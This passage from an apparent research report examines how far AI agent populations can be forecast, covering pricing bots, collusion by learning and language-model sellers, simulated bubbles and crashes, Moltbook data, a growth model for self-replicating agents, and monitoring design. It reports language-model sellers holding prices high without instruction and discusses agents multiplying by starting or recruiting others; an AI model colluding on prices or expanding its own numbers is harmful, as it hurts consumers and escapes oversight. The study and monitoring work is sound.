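In a market, agents influence one another mainly through prices. Even two simple programs can drive a price absurdly high by reacting to each other's prices, as they did on Amazon in 2011 with *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Used copies started at $35.54, but two sellers each offered a new copy for more than $1.7 million, and both prices were rising every day.

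### A predictable runaway

The biologist Michael Eisen followed the prices and worked out the rules behind them, which he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, the other program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen suspects that the second seller did not own the book and needed a margin to buy a copy if somebody ordered one. Each full round multiplied both prices by

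0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

which is an increase of 26.8 per cent a day. At this rate a price doubles in about three days and grows tenfold in less than ten. When Eisen first noticed the pattern, the dearer copy cost $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds give a price within $50 of the actual peak, $23,698,655.93, which the book reached on 18 April.

Errors in such a forecast, measured in dollars, also grow by 26.8 per cent a day, so the Lyapunov exponent is positive (0.238 per day). But the prices are not chaotic, because nothing keeps them within bounds. The error does not grow as a percentage of the price, so a forecaster whose starting price is 1 per cent too high will still be 1 per cent too high a month later.

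The forecast failed when somebody changed the rules. On 19 April the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, and the second seller's program soon followed with $134.97. Eisen's multiplier gives the second price exactly, but nothing in the earlier prices pointed to the first seller's drop. Eisen published the story three days later, according to *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (Gregory, 2011).

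### Sellers that learn

Programs that learn from their own profits are harder to forecast because their rules change with experience. Economists usually study them in repeated Bertrand competition, in which sellers set prices at the same time and, if their goods are identical, the cheapest gets all the customers. Undercutting a rival is profitable as long as the price is above cost, so in a single round the equilibrium price is close to cost. Sellers who compete repeatedly can also sustain much higher prices, and the theory of repeated games does not determine which price they will reach.

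*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reviews experiments with Q-learning, in which a program estimates how much profit each price will bring now and later. In several experiments, competing Q-learners ended up charging well above the competitive level, although nobody had programmed them to do so. In others, the effect disappeared when the programs explored other prices enough. There is also evidence from German petrol stations. In towns with two competing stations, margins rose by 28 per cent when both adopted pricing software, while stations without a local competitor did not change their prices.

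The review concludes that no comprehensive theory predicts when learning sellers will settle, cycle or become chaotic, though the theory of learning in games shows all three are possible. The experiments also cover a narrow range of markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that nearly all the experiments used sellers running the same algorithm, and most had only two sellers. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) found cycles among programs that choose routes through traffic, but leaves open whether sellers that never stop exploring would also cycle.

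### Language-model sellers

The most detailed study of language models as sellers is *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, October 2026). It first ran seven conventional learning algorithms against one another in all 28 possible pairs. After ten million periods, prices were close to cost in 25 of the 28 markets, as the theory for a single round predicts.

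The endpoint forecast was therefore usually right, but it could take a long time to come true. When both sellers learned only from their own profits, the typical market needed about 600,000 periods to settle. That would take more than 11 years if prices changed every ten minutes, as the average price on Amazon reportedly did in 2018. When both sellers used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned, markets settled within 10,000 periods, or about ten weeks at that pace.

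The next tests used language-model agents in two main set-ups. A "full-record" agent reads the complete recent history, including its rival's prices, and sets one price each period. A "summary" agent reads only a summary of its own results and gives probabilities for a list of possible prices. A program then draws prices from these probabilities until the agent revises them, typically 25 periods later.

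Two full-record agents kept prices high and left consumers only 15 per cent of the gains from trade, while two summary agents moved to prices near cost and left consumers 95 per cent. To find out why, the researchers changed the full-record set-up one feature at a time, in a market where the two sellers' goods differed slightly. Prices stayed high when the agents gave probabilities instead of a single price. When they hid the rival's price or summarised the history, the excess over the competitive price fell by roughly half. A forecaster therefore needs to know what information an agent receives as well as which model it runs on.

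Prices in markets with other combinations of agents did not simply fall in between. The table shows five of these markets, each with a maximum price of 0.36. In the three-seller markets, a competitive price would be about 0.11.

| Sellers | What happened | Average price, last 100 of 300 periods |
|---|---|---|
| One full-record agent and one summary agent that sees its rival's price | Both near the maximum after about 45 periods | 0.36 |
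| The same pair with the rival's price hidden from the summary agent | Repeated cycles | 0.26 |
| Two full-record agents and one summary agent | Undercutting until prices were near cost | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Three full-record agents | Repeated falls and recoveries | 0.26 |
| Four full-record agents | Early falls, then the maximum price from period 74 | 0.36 |

In the cycles, one agent raised its price, others undercut it to win customers, and an agent then restored the high price. In the run with four full-record agents, attempts to raise the price kept failing at first, but then all four agents held the maximum price until the end. A forecast based only on the early part of that run could have missed the change.

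The researchers ran each of these markets only once, so the difference between three and four sellers may be due to chance. Single runs also cannot show how quickly two nearly identical markets would diverge, which a forecaster would need to know to calculate how far ahead the markets can be forecast. There is little public data from real markets to use instead, because companies started using language models for pricing only recently, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026).

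### Imitating a seller with a simple rule

Bichler and colleagues also tried to forecast the summary agent with a much simpler algorithm. At each update the algorithm keeps most of the agent's previous probabilities and moves some weight towards prices that have recently earned a profit. If it tries prices above the one the agent currently uses most, they are only slightly higher.

Persistence, which predicts no change, was the most accurate forecast for the next update alone, because the agent changed its average price noticeably in only 22 per cent of updates. In those updates, the search part of the algorithm was more accurate than persistence against every type of opponent. When the algorithm replaced the agent for whole games of 2,000 periods, its average error in the final price was about 40 per cent smaller than the next best method's.

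This is good evidence that a few simple rules can forecast where some language-model sellers will end up. The researchers tested the algorithm on new random draws but with the same types of opponent they had used to fit it, so it may do worse against unfamiliar ones. The algorithm also does not describe full-record agents, which often mentioned in their written reasoning how a rival would respond to a price cut.

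### Bubbles in a simulated asset market

Traders in shares or other assets care about what others will pay later, which gives their expectations more influence over the price. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a 2008 laboratory experiment with language models in place of people. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods and earn more the closer their forecasts are. They do not see each other's forecasts, and they do not know the formula that sets the price:

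price now = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the asset's average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 per cent. The dividends are worth 3/0.05, or 60, which is the asset's fundamental value. If all the agents forecast 60, the price is 60.

The pull towards 60 is weak. If the average forecast is 200, the price is 193, close to what the agents expected. Now suppose that all the agents expect the gap between the price and 60 to grow by 10 per cent per period. The latest price they know is two periods older than the one they must forecast, so they multiply the last gap they saw by 1.21. Dividing the result by 1.05 gives the actual gap just one period after the last one they saw, so the gap has grown by 15 per cent in one period. The price has risen faster than the agents expected, which encourages them to forecast an even steeper rise.

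The researchers tested 15 models, each in markets where all six agents ran on that model. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods. The table shows some of the results, with the human groups from 2008 for comparison.

| Traders | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
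| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Humans | 6 | 83% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0% | – | – |

Five of the 15 models produced bubbles. Three kept the price at or very close to 60, and the other seven produced no bubbles but mostly made biased forecasts. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles occur only with models of middling ability, which can extrapolate an accelerating trend but do not settle on the fundamental value. Qwen3-14B's bubbles disappeared when the researchers switched off its reasoning, which supports the idea that bubbles require the ability to extrapolate such a trend.

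Once a few runs had shown how a model behaved, it was therefore easy to forecast whether a market would have a bubble, except with Qwen3-32B. The samples are small, however, and six bubbles in six runs are compatible with a true bubble rate as low as about 60 per cent.

### Mixed markets

The researchers then put six different models into one market and ran it 50 times, changing only the random seed. On their own, two of the models had always produced bubbles, two had never done so but had made biased forecasts, and two had stayed at or near 60. Bubbles formed in 52 per cent of the mixed runs, although the models that normally produce them were in the minority. No outside event disturbed any of the markets.

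Early calm did not reliably predict later calm. In six runs, a bubble formed after about 25 fairly quiet periods, while 15 runs stayed quiet throughout. A forecaster who had seen 25 quiet periods would therefore put the chance of a bubble at roughly 6 in 21, or 29 per cent. It would be somewhat lower if some of the nine runs with volatile prices but no bubble also started quietly.

The variation probably arises because the models adapt to one another. The price rose well above 650, which could not have happened if the two models that normally forecast 60 had kept doing so. Chance differences in the early forecasts may determine whether enough agents start following a trend for the rest to join them. Agents also differed in markets with a single model, but nearly all of them leaned towards the same outcome.

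Tests of a single model are also misleading because models adapt to the other traders. Gemini 3 Flash forecast a price of exactly 60 in every period when it traded only with copies of itself. In a market with five Qwen3-14B agents, it soon began to predict the others' forecasts and follow the trend. It earned more than they did, and bubbles rose and collapsed faster than in markets with only Qwen3-14B. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously, and bubbles took longer to build.

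Some mixed markets are predictable. Every market with five Qwen3-14B agents and one other model produced a bubble. Highly variable outcomes appeared in only one mixture, so nobody knows how common such mixtures are. For that mixture, a forecaster could give the probability of a bubble but not say whether the next run would have one.

### Traders with a shared estimate of value

Other simulated markets become steadier as language models take over more of the trading. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes a market for one asset whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two thirds. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were language-model agents that received a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value each round.

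For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as the share of language-model traders grew. With no random traders left, the average gap was between 1.3 and 2.1, so anyone who knew the true value could forecast the price well.

In a second experiment, all the agents also read the same market commentary. Mixed and vague comments did little harm. But when every comment wrongly said that the estimate of value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, the price followed the true value less closely as the share of language-model traders rose. With only language-model traders, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Agents that had always traded in the right direction with vague commentary did so only 42 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

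Adding traders makes a price more accurate if their errors are independent, because the errors cancel out. Ross and colleagues give a formula for what happens if they are not. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's error, N the number of agents and ρ the average correlation between their errors. The variance of the average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. In a separate test of seven models, σ² was 0.021 and the second part was 0.010. Ten such agents would have a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if their errors were independent, and adding another 90 would reduce it only to about 0.010.

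More capable models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. The evidence is weaker than 21 pairwise comparisons would suggest, because all the pairs come from the same seven models, so one unusual model affects six pairs. If the pattern holds, adding more traders or suppliers will not make such a market much easier to forecast, and the text the agents have all read will matter more.

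These results are consistent with *Machine Spirits* because the two markets reward different behaviour. Ross and colleagues' agents received an estimate of the true value and could profit by trading towards it. In *Machine Spirits*, agents earned money by forecasting the price, which depended on the other agents' forecasts, so an agent that kept forecasting 60 during a bubble earned nothing.

### A comparison with human traders

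Economists can often forecast where a market of human traders will settle, even though they cannot forecast each trade. The classic evidence is a set of double-auction experiments that Vernon Smith published in 1962. In a double auction, buyers raise their bids and sellers lower their asking prices until a bid meets an asking price. Each trader knew only their own limit, the most they would pay or the least they would accept. Within a few rounds, prices nevertheless moved close to the level at which supply equals demand.

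*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of these experiments with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all language-model agents. Their limits ranged from $0.75 to $3.25, so theory predicts a price of $2.00 and six trades per round. The table shows how far a typical trade was from $2.00, as a percentage of that price, and what share of the possible gains the traders achieved.

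| Traders | Distance from $2.00, round 1 | Distance from $2.00, round 5 | Share of gains, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 11.8% | 3.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 72% |

By the fifth round, a typical trade between people was 7 cents from the predicted price of $2.00, compared with 23 cents for GPT-5.4 mini and 56 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average prices were closer to the prediction, between $1.82 and $2.33 in every round for all three models, because trades above and below $2.00 partly cancelled out.

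The markets converged poorly partly because the agents bargained too hard. Most improved the best offer by only one cent at a time, and a round ended after 300 turns. GPT-5.4 agents rarely accepted a price until bids and asking prices had almost met, so they made only two to four trades per round on average. With more time, they might have come closer to the prediction. The human figures come from a single experiment, whereas each model's figures are averages of ten runs.

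Struski and colleagues warn that prices above the competitive level suggest collusion among language-model sellers only if sellers that are not colluding would charge competitive prices. In their study, non-colluding agents often did not.

### Crashes and the number of agents

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9 per cent, briefly erasing nearly a trillion dollars in market value, and recovered within the hour. A trader had placed a large sell order, and fewer and fewer others were willing to buy as prices became more volatile.

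Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated how language-model traders might cause or worsen such a crash. They first measured how often three models would buy, sell or hold a share after different news and price changes. Simulated agents, each with 300 shares, then used these frequencies to decide what to do every four minutes. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below the true value of $100. The table shows how many of 50 runs with agents based on DeepSeek V4 Flash had a crash, meaning a fall of at least 5 per cent.

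| Agents | Crashes after a false news report | Crashes after a large sale by another trader |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | – |
| 150 | 30% | – |
| 200 | 92% | 32% |
| 300 | 100% | 94% |

Without any agents, the news report would have lowered the price by 0.1 per cent and the large sale would have lowered it by 2.6 per cent. As the number of agents rises from 100 to 200, the news report goes from almost harmless to almost certain to cause a crash. A forecaster who knows that a market has 50 or 400 such agents can therefore predict a shock's effect with some confidence, but near 150 agents the outcome depends largely on chance.

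Part of the reason is that trading makes the market more fragile. In the simulation, the other traders buy 80 shares per second for every dollar that the price is below $100. Two hundred agents that sell everything within four minutes offer at most 250 shares per second, which would lower the price by only about $3 if the sales were spread evenly. But each agent sells all 300 of its shares at once. This makes the price more volatile, and each further sale can then move it up to five times as much.

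The threshold depends on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna agents sold after bad news but never in response to price changes alone, so they did not add to the effect of the large sale. With Gemini 3.5 Flash agents, the sale caused a crash in 58 per cent of runs, but only when there were 600 of them.

The threshold also depends on small details of the measured responses. Wang and Saxena had only nine answers for each situation, so they resampled those answers to see how much the results might change. After the large sale, the estimated share of runs with a crash ranged from 40 to 100 per cent for 300 DeepSeek agents, and from 0 to 100 per cent for 800 Gemini agents. Nine answers are too few to forecast the effect of a sale in a market near its threshold.

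The numbers of agents apply only to a thinly traded share like the simulated one. The agents follow fixed probabilities, so they cannot learn from a crash or adapt to one another as the agents in *Machine Spirits* did. How often they make decisions also affects how far the price falls. In a simulated crash as large as the one in 2010, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent, and to 35.9 per cent when they decided every minute. A rule that froze the agents' orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall stopped them from making this crash worse.

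### Forecasts that traders act on

A forecast of a share price can change the price. Suppose a share costs $100 and traders learn of a reliable forecast that it will cost $110 tomorrow. They will buy it today at any price well below $110, so most of the rise happens at once, leaving little to gain for anyone who reads the forecast later. The direction of the price is therefore hard to forecast in a market where many traders look for such opportunities, even if the traders follow simple rules.

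The experiments with language-model sellers show a similar effect when a rival can exploit a pattern. A full-record agent learned to anticipate an opponent that always undercut the last price it had seen, and took most of the profit. In another run the full-record agent was itself predictable, keeping its price high while a conventional learning algorithm stayed slightly cheaper and earned 71 per cent of the profit over the run. After about 200 periods the agent gave up its high price, and both sellers' prices fell. A forecaster who had studied those 200 periods would have confidently made a wrong forecast for the next hundred.

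A price can remain predictable when nobody can profit from the forecast. Eisen and his friends could predict the price of the fly book to five digits and discussed how to exploit this. Traders usually profit from an overpriced share by borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later, but this does not work when nobody is buying at that price. A forecast can also cause the change it predicts, as in *Machine Spirits*, where expecting a higher price raised the price.

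The size of price movements, known as volatility, is often easier to forecast than their direction. In real markets, large movements tend to cluster together, as do calm days. Robert Engle introduced a standard model of this pattern in 1982. If traders learn that a share will probably move by 3 per cent tomorrow, but not in which direction, they have no reason to buy or sell it today to profit from the movement. They can trade options, whose value depends on volatility, but this mainly changes option prices. The forecast can therefore stay accurate after everyone knows it.

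Even so, acting on a volatility forecast can affect volatility. If many funds sell shares whenever they expect a turbulent week, their sales may help make it turbulent. Similar trading agents would be especially likely to have this effect, because many of them would probably sell at the same time.

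## Moltbook, a public network of AI agents

Most of the agent populations discussed so far were experiments that researchers could stop and restart. Moltbook, a public discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, is the closest thing to a population outside experimental control. Several research teams have recorded what happened there, but it happened only once and under changing conditions.

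### How the site works

Moltbook copies Reddit's design. Agents post in topic-based communities and comment and vote on one another's posts, while people are supposed only to watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its owner's computer. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain that an owner installs a file from Moltbook that instructs the agent to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server at regular intervals and follow it. The checklist has the agent look at the feed and perhaps comment or post. Moltbook's operators can change the behaviour of nearly every agent at once by editing the checklist.

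Meta agreed to buy the site on 10 March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook the Reddit style platform built for AI agents* reported that existing users could keep using it temporarily. The site was still running in early October, when De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 10,000 new posts a day.

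Researchers collect the data by repeatedly requesting new posts and comments through the site's public API. The longest record, by De Marzo and colleagues, runs from 27 January to 6 October and contains 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 agents. It includes essentially all posts from the launch weeks but only about 85 per cent of new posts from June onwards. De Marzo and colleagues set aside 33,578 posts that spam programs had flooded with comments. These posts held about half of all the stored comments.

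Other crawls caught much less. For nearly the same 12 days, *Let There Be Claws* has 20,040 posts and *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) has 232,000. A forecaster who fitted a model to one crawl and tested it on another could therefore see a large error caused by the difference in coverage, not by the agents' behaviour.

### How much people steered the agents

Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them. Only about 12 per cent of the registered agents ever posted or commented. Owners wrote their agents' instructions and could tell them to post at any time. For a while, a security flaw let people post directly as any agent.

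In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly even intervals, and an owner who steps in should make those intervals less even. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their mean. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3 per cent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

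These percentages are doubtful, because irregular timing can have other causes. An agent that posted at completely random moments would score about 1 without human help, and a script that posts in bursts would score higher. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents still present at the end of their crawl, and took it as a sign of automation, since many of these agents acted less than a minute apart.

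Li checked the method mainly against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart on 3 February, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, which fits the idea that owners were involved. But the dates are hard to reconcile with the crawl in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), which recorded 19,753 agents interacting on 2 February, when the site should have been offline.

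The timing of posts is separate evidence of human influence. *Let There Be Claws* reports that 54.8 per cent of posts fell within six hours of the day, compared with the 25 per cent expected if posts were spread evenly. Brach and colleagues cite a finding that activity peaked during North American and European working hours, which suggests that people triggered many of the posts.

A few owners could also move the totals by themselves, so forecasting total activity on such a site partly means forecasting what those few people will do. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all the comments in Li's data, almost all of them on 5 February, and then practically stopped. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) mapped a comment network and found that a core of 0.9 per cent of the accounts held a large share of the connections.

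### The burst and the decline

In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) counted one post on 27 January, 44 on 28 January, about 400 on 29 January and about 7,400 on 30 January, when the site gained widespread public attention. The table gives Li and colleagues' counts of the agents that took part in comment exchanges on each of the following days, except 1 February, for which they have no figure.

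| Date | Agents | Comments and replies |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 3,254 | 38,917 |
| 31 January | 6,753 | 95,632 |
| 2 February | 19,753 | 163,976 |
| 3 February | 7,783 | 118,858 |
| 4 February | 23,262 | 395,906 |
| 5 February | 12,373 | 437,684 |
| 6 February | 9,723 | 256,200 |
| 7 February | 10,257 | 143,352 |
| 8 February | 8,420 | 96,241 |

A persistence forecast, which assumes that tomorrow will be like today, would have done badly at first. The forecast made on 2 February for the next day's number of agents would have been two and a half times the true number, and the one made on 3 February would have been a third of the true number. From 5 February, the errors would have been between 5 and 27 per cent.

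The date when activity peaked depends on the crawl. Zerhoudi and colleagues report more than 15,000 daily active agents in early February and a peak of 33,790 on 11 February. In De Marzo and colleagues' data, the number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell to less than a tenth of that. By October, only a few tens of new agents were becoming active each day.

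### Stable activity and silent agents

Li and colleagues concluded that after its initial burst the site had settled into a "high-activity yet relatively stabilized state". Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7 per cent of the agents with at least five actions had already gone silent two days before their crawl ended. Both findings can be true because Li and colleagues' data stop on 8 February, while the other crawl continues to 9 March. A few days of fairly steady activity after a peak are little help in forecasting the following month.

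The two studies also measured different things. Li and colleagues measured how much happened each day, while Zerhoudi and colleagues tracked what became of each agent. If 1,000 new agents arrived every day for 40 days and each stayed for three days, the number active each day would hold steady at 3,000 from the third day on. Yet only 4,000 of the 40,000 agents would be active in the last two days, and the other 90 per cent would have gone silent.

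The 92.7 per cent figure therefore shows rapid turnover but does not, by itself, show that the population is shrinking. It also counts an agent that posts once a week as silent most of the time. The fall in weekly active agents is better evidence of decline.

Turnover matters to a forecaster because the agents present next month will mostly be different from those present now. *Let There Be Claws* reports a median of 2.48 minutes between an agent's first and last recorded action. Because stays are so short, the number of active agents depends mainly on how many new ones arrive, which on Moltbook depended on people.

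### Patterns that stayed the same

Some averages were much steadier than the population. De Marzo and colleagues measured how quickly posts stop attracting comments. If N(t) is the number of comments a post has received by age t, its growth over the last half hour is

γ(t) = average of N(t)/N(t − 30 minutes) − 1

and they found that γ falls roughly as t^(−1.23). If posts that are an hour old gain 20 per cent more comments in half an hour, posts that are ten hours old gain about 1.2 per cent, since 10^1.23 is about 17. Because the exponent is steeper than −1, these increases add up to a finite total, so a forecaster can estimate the average final number of comments from an early count. At exactly −1 the total would keep growing without limit, though very slowly.

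The researchers checked seven groups of posts, written on the 15th of each month from February to August, and found nearly the same decay in all of them, although the number of active agents had collapsed. This decay is the best candidate on Moltbook for a forecast that holds for months. It applies only to averages, and only to posts with fewer than 100 comments, which make up 99.5 per cent of posts but receive only about 38 per cent of comments. Individual posts stay active for anywhere from minutes to weeks.

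Not every early pattern lasted. During the launch, the number of comments per post followed a power law, in which very large discussions are rare but not extremely rare. Over the full eight months, a curve with fewer very large discussions fitted better.

The average content of posts also settled quickly. Li and colleagues represented each post's meaning as a list of numbers and averaged the lists for each day. After the first few days these averages barely changed, though individual posts still differed widely. Agents did not start writing posts more like the ones they had commented on, or more like their own most upvoted posts. If agents influence one another so little, the average probably stays steady because they share models and instructions, not because they interact.

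Agents elsewhere have copied one another much more than those on Moltbook. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied thousands of agents that used a small public wiki in June 2026 to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. Three simple models of copying, each with one adjustable number, reproduced how many agents met on a page, which pieces they built their names from, and how pages were consistent within themselves but different from one another. Reproducing these overall patterns is easier than predicting what the next agent will write.

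### Bursts instead of random arrivals

If agents acted independently, at random moments and at a constant average rate, a daily total averaging 10,000 posts would typically vary by only about 100. The gaps between one agent's actions would follow an exponential distribution.

Zerhoudi and colleagues tested the assumption that actions arrive at random on 545,833 gaps between actions by 100 very active agents, and rejected it. The share of gaps below a given length differed from the share expected under that assumption by up to 42 percentage points. Pooling agents that act at different rates could explain part of this difference, because it distorts the distribution even if each agent acts at random. But 26 per cent of the gaps were shorter than a second, which suggests that scripts send many actions at once and then pause. Margins of error based on random arrivals would therefore be much too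 narrow.

### What horizon could be claimed

None of these studies made a forecast in advance and scored it, so any estimate of how far ahead Moltbook can be forecast has to come from the existing record. The study of 461 ecological records required at least 30 observations. Li and colleagues have only 11 daily counts. The 40-day crawl exceeds the minimum, as does the eight-month record, whether counted in days (253) or weeks (36).

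Frequent changes in conditions are a bigger problem than length, though. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found six changes in five weeks. The table shows four of them, with averages for the week before and the week after each change. For the last change, the later averages cover only four days.

| Date | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Limits on agents in their first 24 hours | New agents' first-day actions fell by 88% |
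| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | Puzzles to verify posts, looser rules on following | Posts per day rose by 160% |
| About 1 March | Checklist rewritten | Posts per day fell by 48% |

These comparisons have no control group, and other things changed in the same weeks, so the instructions may not fully explain each shift. But a forecaster who had extrapolated the number of posts on 24 February would have been badly wrong within a week. The longest interval between the six changes was 11 days, which is too short to learn how the population behaves under one set of rules.

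Two other influences are missing from the data. Owners could switch an agent to a new language model at any time, and only 1.5 per cent of agents name their model in their profile, so nobody can tell when the agents' models changed. News coverage brought in the first wave of agents, which nobody could have predicted from the few hundred posts made before 30 January.

The record therefore supports forecasting the number of posts or active agents in February and March at most a few days ahead, and not across a change of rules. The slow decline later in the year was probably easier to forecast, but nobody has tested this. The average decay of comments could plausibly be forecast several months ahead.

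### Forecasting the number of agents

The most literal population forecast predicts how many agents there will be. People registered the agents on Moltbook, but agents could also increase their own population by starting new agents or recruiting existing ones. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) adapts a standard ecological growth model to this case.

Take the time that one attempt to add agents lasts as the unit of time, and let N be the number of agents. If the attempt succeeds, it adds κ new agents for each existing one on average. Whether or not it succeeds, a fraction μ of the agents is lost. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, the population changes at the rate

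dN/dt = N(κp − μ)

It grows if p is above μ/κ and shrinks if p is below. When agents work alone, p is the same at every population size, so size has no effect on whether the population grows. When they collaborate, p rises with N. Crawley and Tanaka assume that

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate at a size N₀ that someone has tested, and β measures how much collaboration helps. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

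N* = N₀ [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

A population smaller than N* dies out, and a larger one keeps growing, at least until resources run short. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, and it occurs in species whose members depend on one another to survive. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, a population needs a 20 per cent success rate to replace its losses, and β is 0.035. The critical size, N*, is then about 463. Someone who tested only 16 agents would see them die out and might wrongly expect 500 to do the same.

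Small measurement errors change this threshold a lot. If β is 0.030, N* is 811, and if β is 0.040, it is 304. An error of one percentage point in p₀ changes N* to 336 or 635. With a threshold of 463, a population of 500 is forecast to grow, but it would die out if the true threshold were 635 or 811.

Briefly observing the population would not show which side of the threshold it is on. If κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, populations that start 5 per cent below and 5 per cent above the threshold have 440 and 486 agents. According to the equation, they reach only 433 and 494 after ten periods, but about 220 and 920 after 95. The Lyapunov exponent near the threshold is just 0.028 per period, so a small error in the starting population grows slowly, but it can eventually reverse the predicted outcome.

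Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not say that any existing population is near a threshold. They assume that resources never run short and that the fraction lost does not depend on population size. Their equation also gives only the expected number of agents, and the actual number can differ greatly by chance. All the agents share one attempt, so its success or failure affects the whole population, and adding agents does not reduce this variation.

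With the same values, a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8. One failure reduces the population of 486 to 389, below the threshold, and one success raises the population of 440 to 792, above it. The result of the next attempt therefore matters more than whether the population starts above or below the threshold. Even at the threshold, where the expected number stays constant, a typical run of one success and four failures shrinks the population by 26 per cent. For a population near the threshold, a forecaster could give a probability of growth, but could not reliably predict whether it will grow or shrink.

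## What monitoring would need to record

Researchers who study Moltbook can use only what the site makes public, which mostly leaves out the agents' models and their owners' instructions. A regulator or a platform's operator could decide in advance what to record. Most of what they would need to record follows from the limits on forecasting.

### Group variables

A forecast horizon exists only for a particular variable and tolerance, so whoever monitors the agents first has to choose what to forecast, such as an average price or the share of agents that hold an opinion. They should record the spread as well as the average. If half a group moves from 50 to 90 on a 100-point scale and the other half moves from 50 to 10, the average stays at 50.

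Monitoring would also need to record how many observations each figure is based on. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) describes a standing monitor of Moltbook that took 231 samples of posts in April and May 2026. One of its measures was how evenly the posts used their vocabulary. In May, when the number of posts per sample varied, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of posts. Leaving out six small samples turned an apparent fall in evenness between April and May into an apparent rise. When Kopteva compared equal numbers of words, vocabulary use was clearly less even in May than in April, with or without those six samples.

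*Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents' behaviour drifts as they interact, which makes a fixed baseline useless. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) found that individual agents on Moltbook wrote about a narrower range of topics as they aged. A monitor therefore has to keep updating its baseline. It should also keep the old baselines, or a slow change for the worse will never trigger an alarm.

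### How often to record

If errors grow at the rate λ, the Lyapunov exponent, they multiply by e^(λh) between two observations a time h apart. When h is too long, the monitor sees two unrelated states and learns nothing about how one became the other. Three observations per doubling of the error is a reasonable minimum, which gives

h = ln 2 / (3λ)

The plankton tank had an exponent of 0.057 per day, which makes h about four days, so counting twice a week was just often enough. The language-model committee that diverged fastest had a slope of 0.0947 per round, which makes h 2.4 rounds. If such a committee completed a round every minute, daily monitoring would record only one round in every 1,440.

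Kopteva's samples were typically 5.75 hours apart, which was too long to follow how the content changed. After Kopteva subtracted what all the samples had in common, the average content of consecutive samples had a similarity of only 0.36 to 0.39, where 1 would mean the same content. The content was losing its resemblance to earlier content within about four to six hours, roughly the gap between samples. With hourly samples, the similarity between consecutive samples would be about 0.84, and a monitor could follow the decline. These similarities measure how fast content changes rather than how fast forecast errors grow, but a monitor that samples too rarely to track the content will probably also miss the growth in errors.

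λ is unknown before monitoring starts, so the safest course is to log every action with its time and thin out the record later. This is far easier with software than in studies of plankton.

### How long to record

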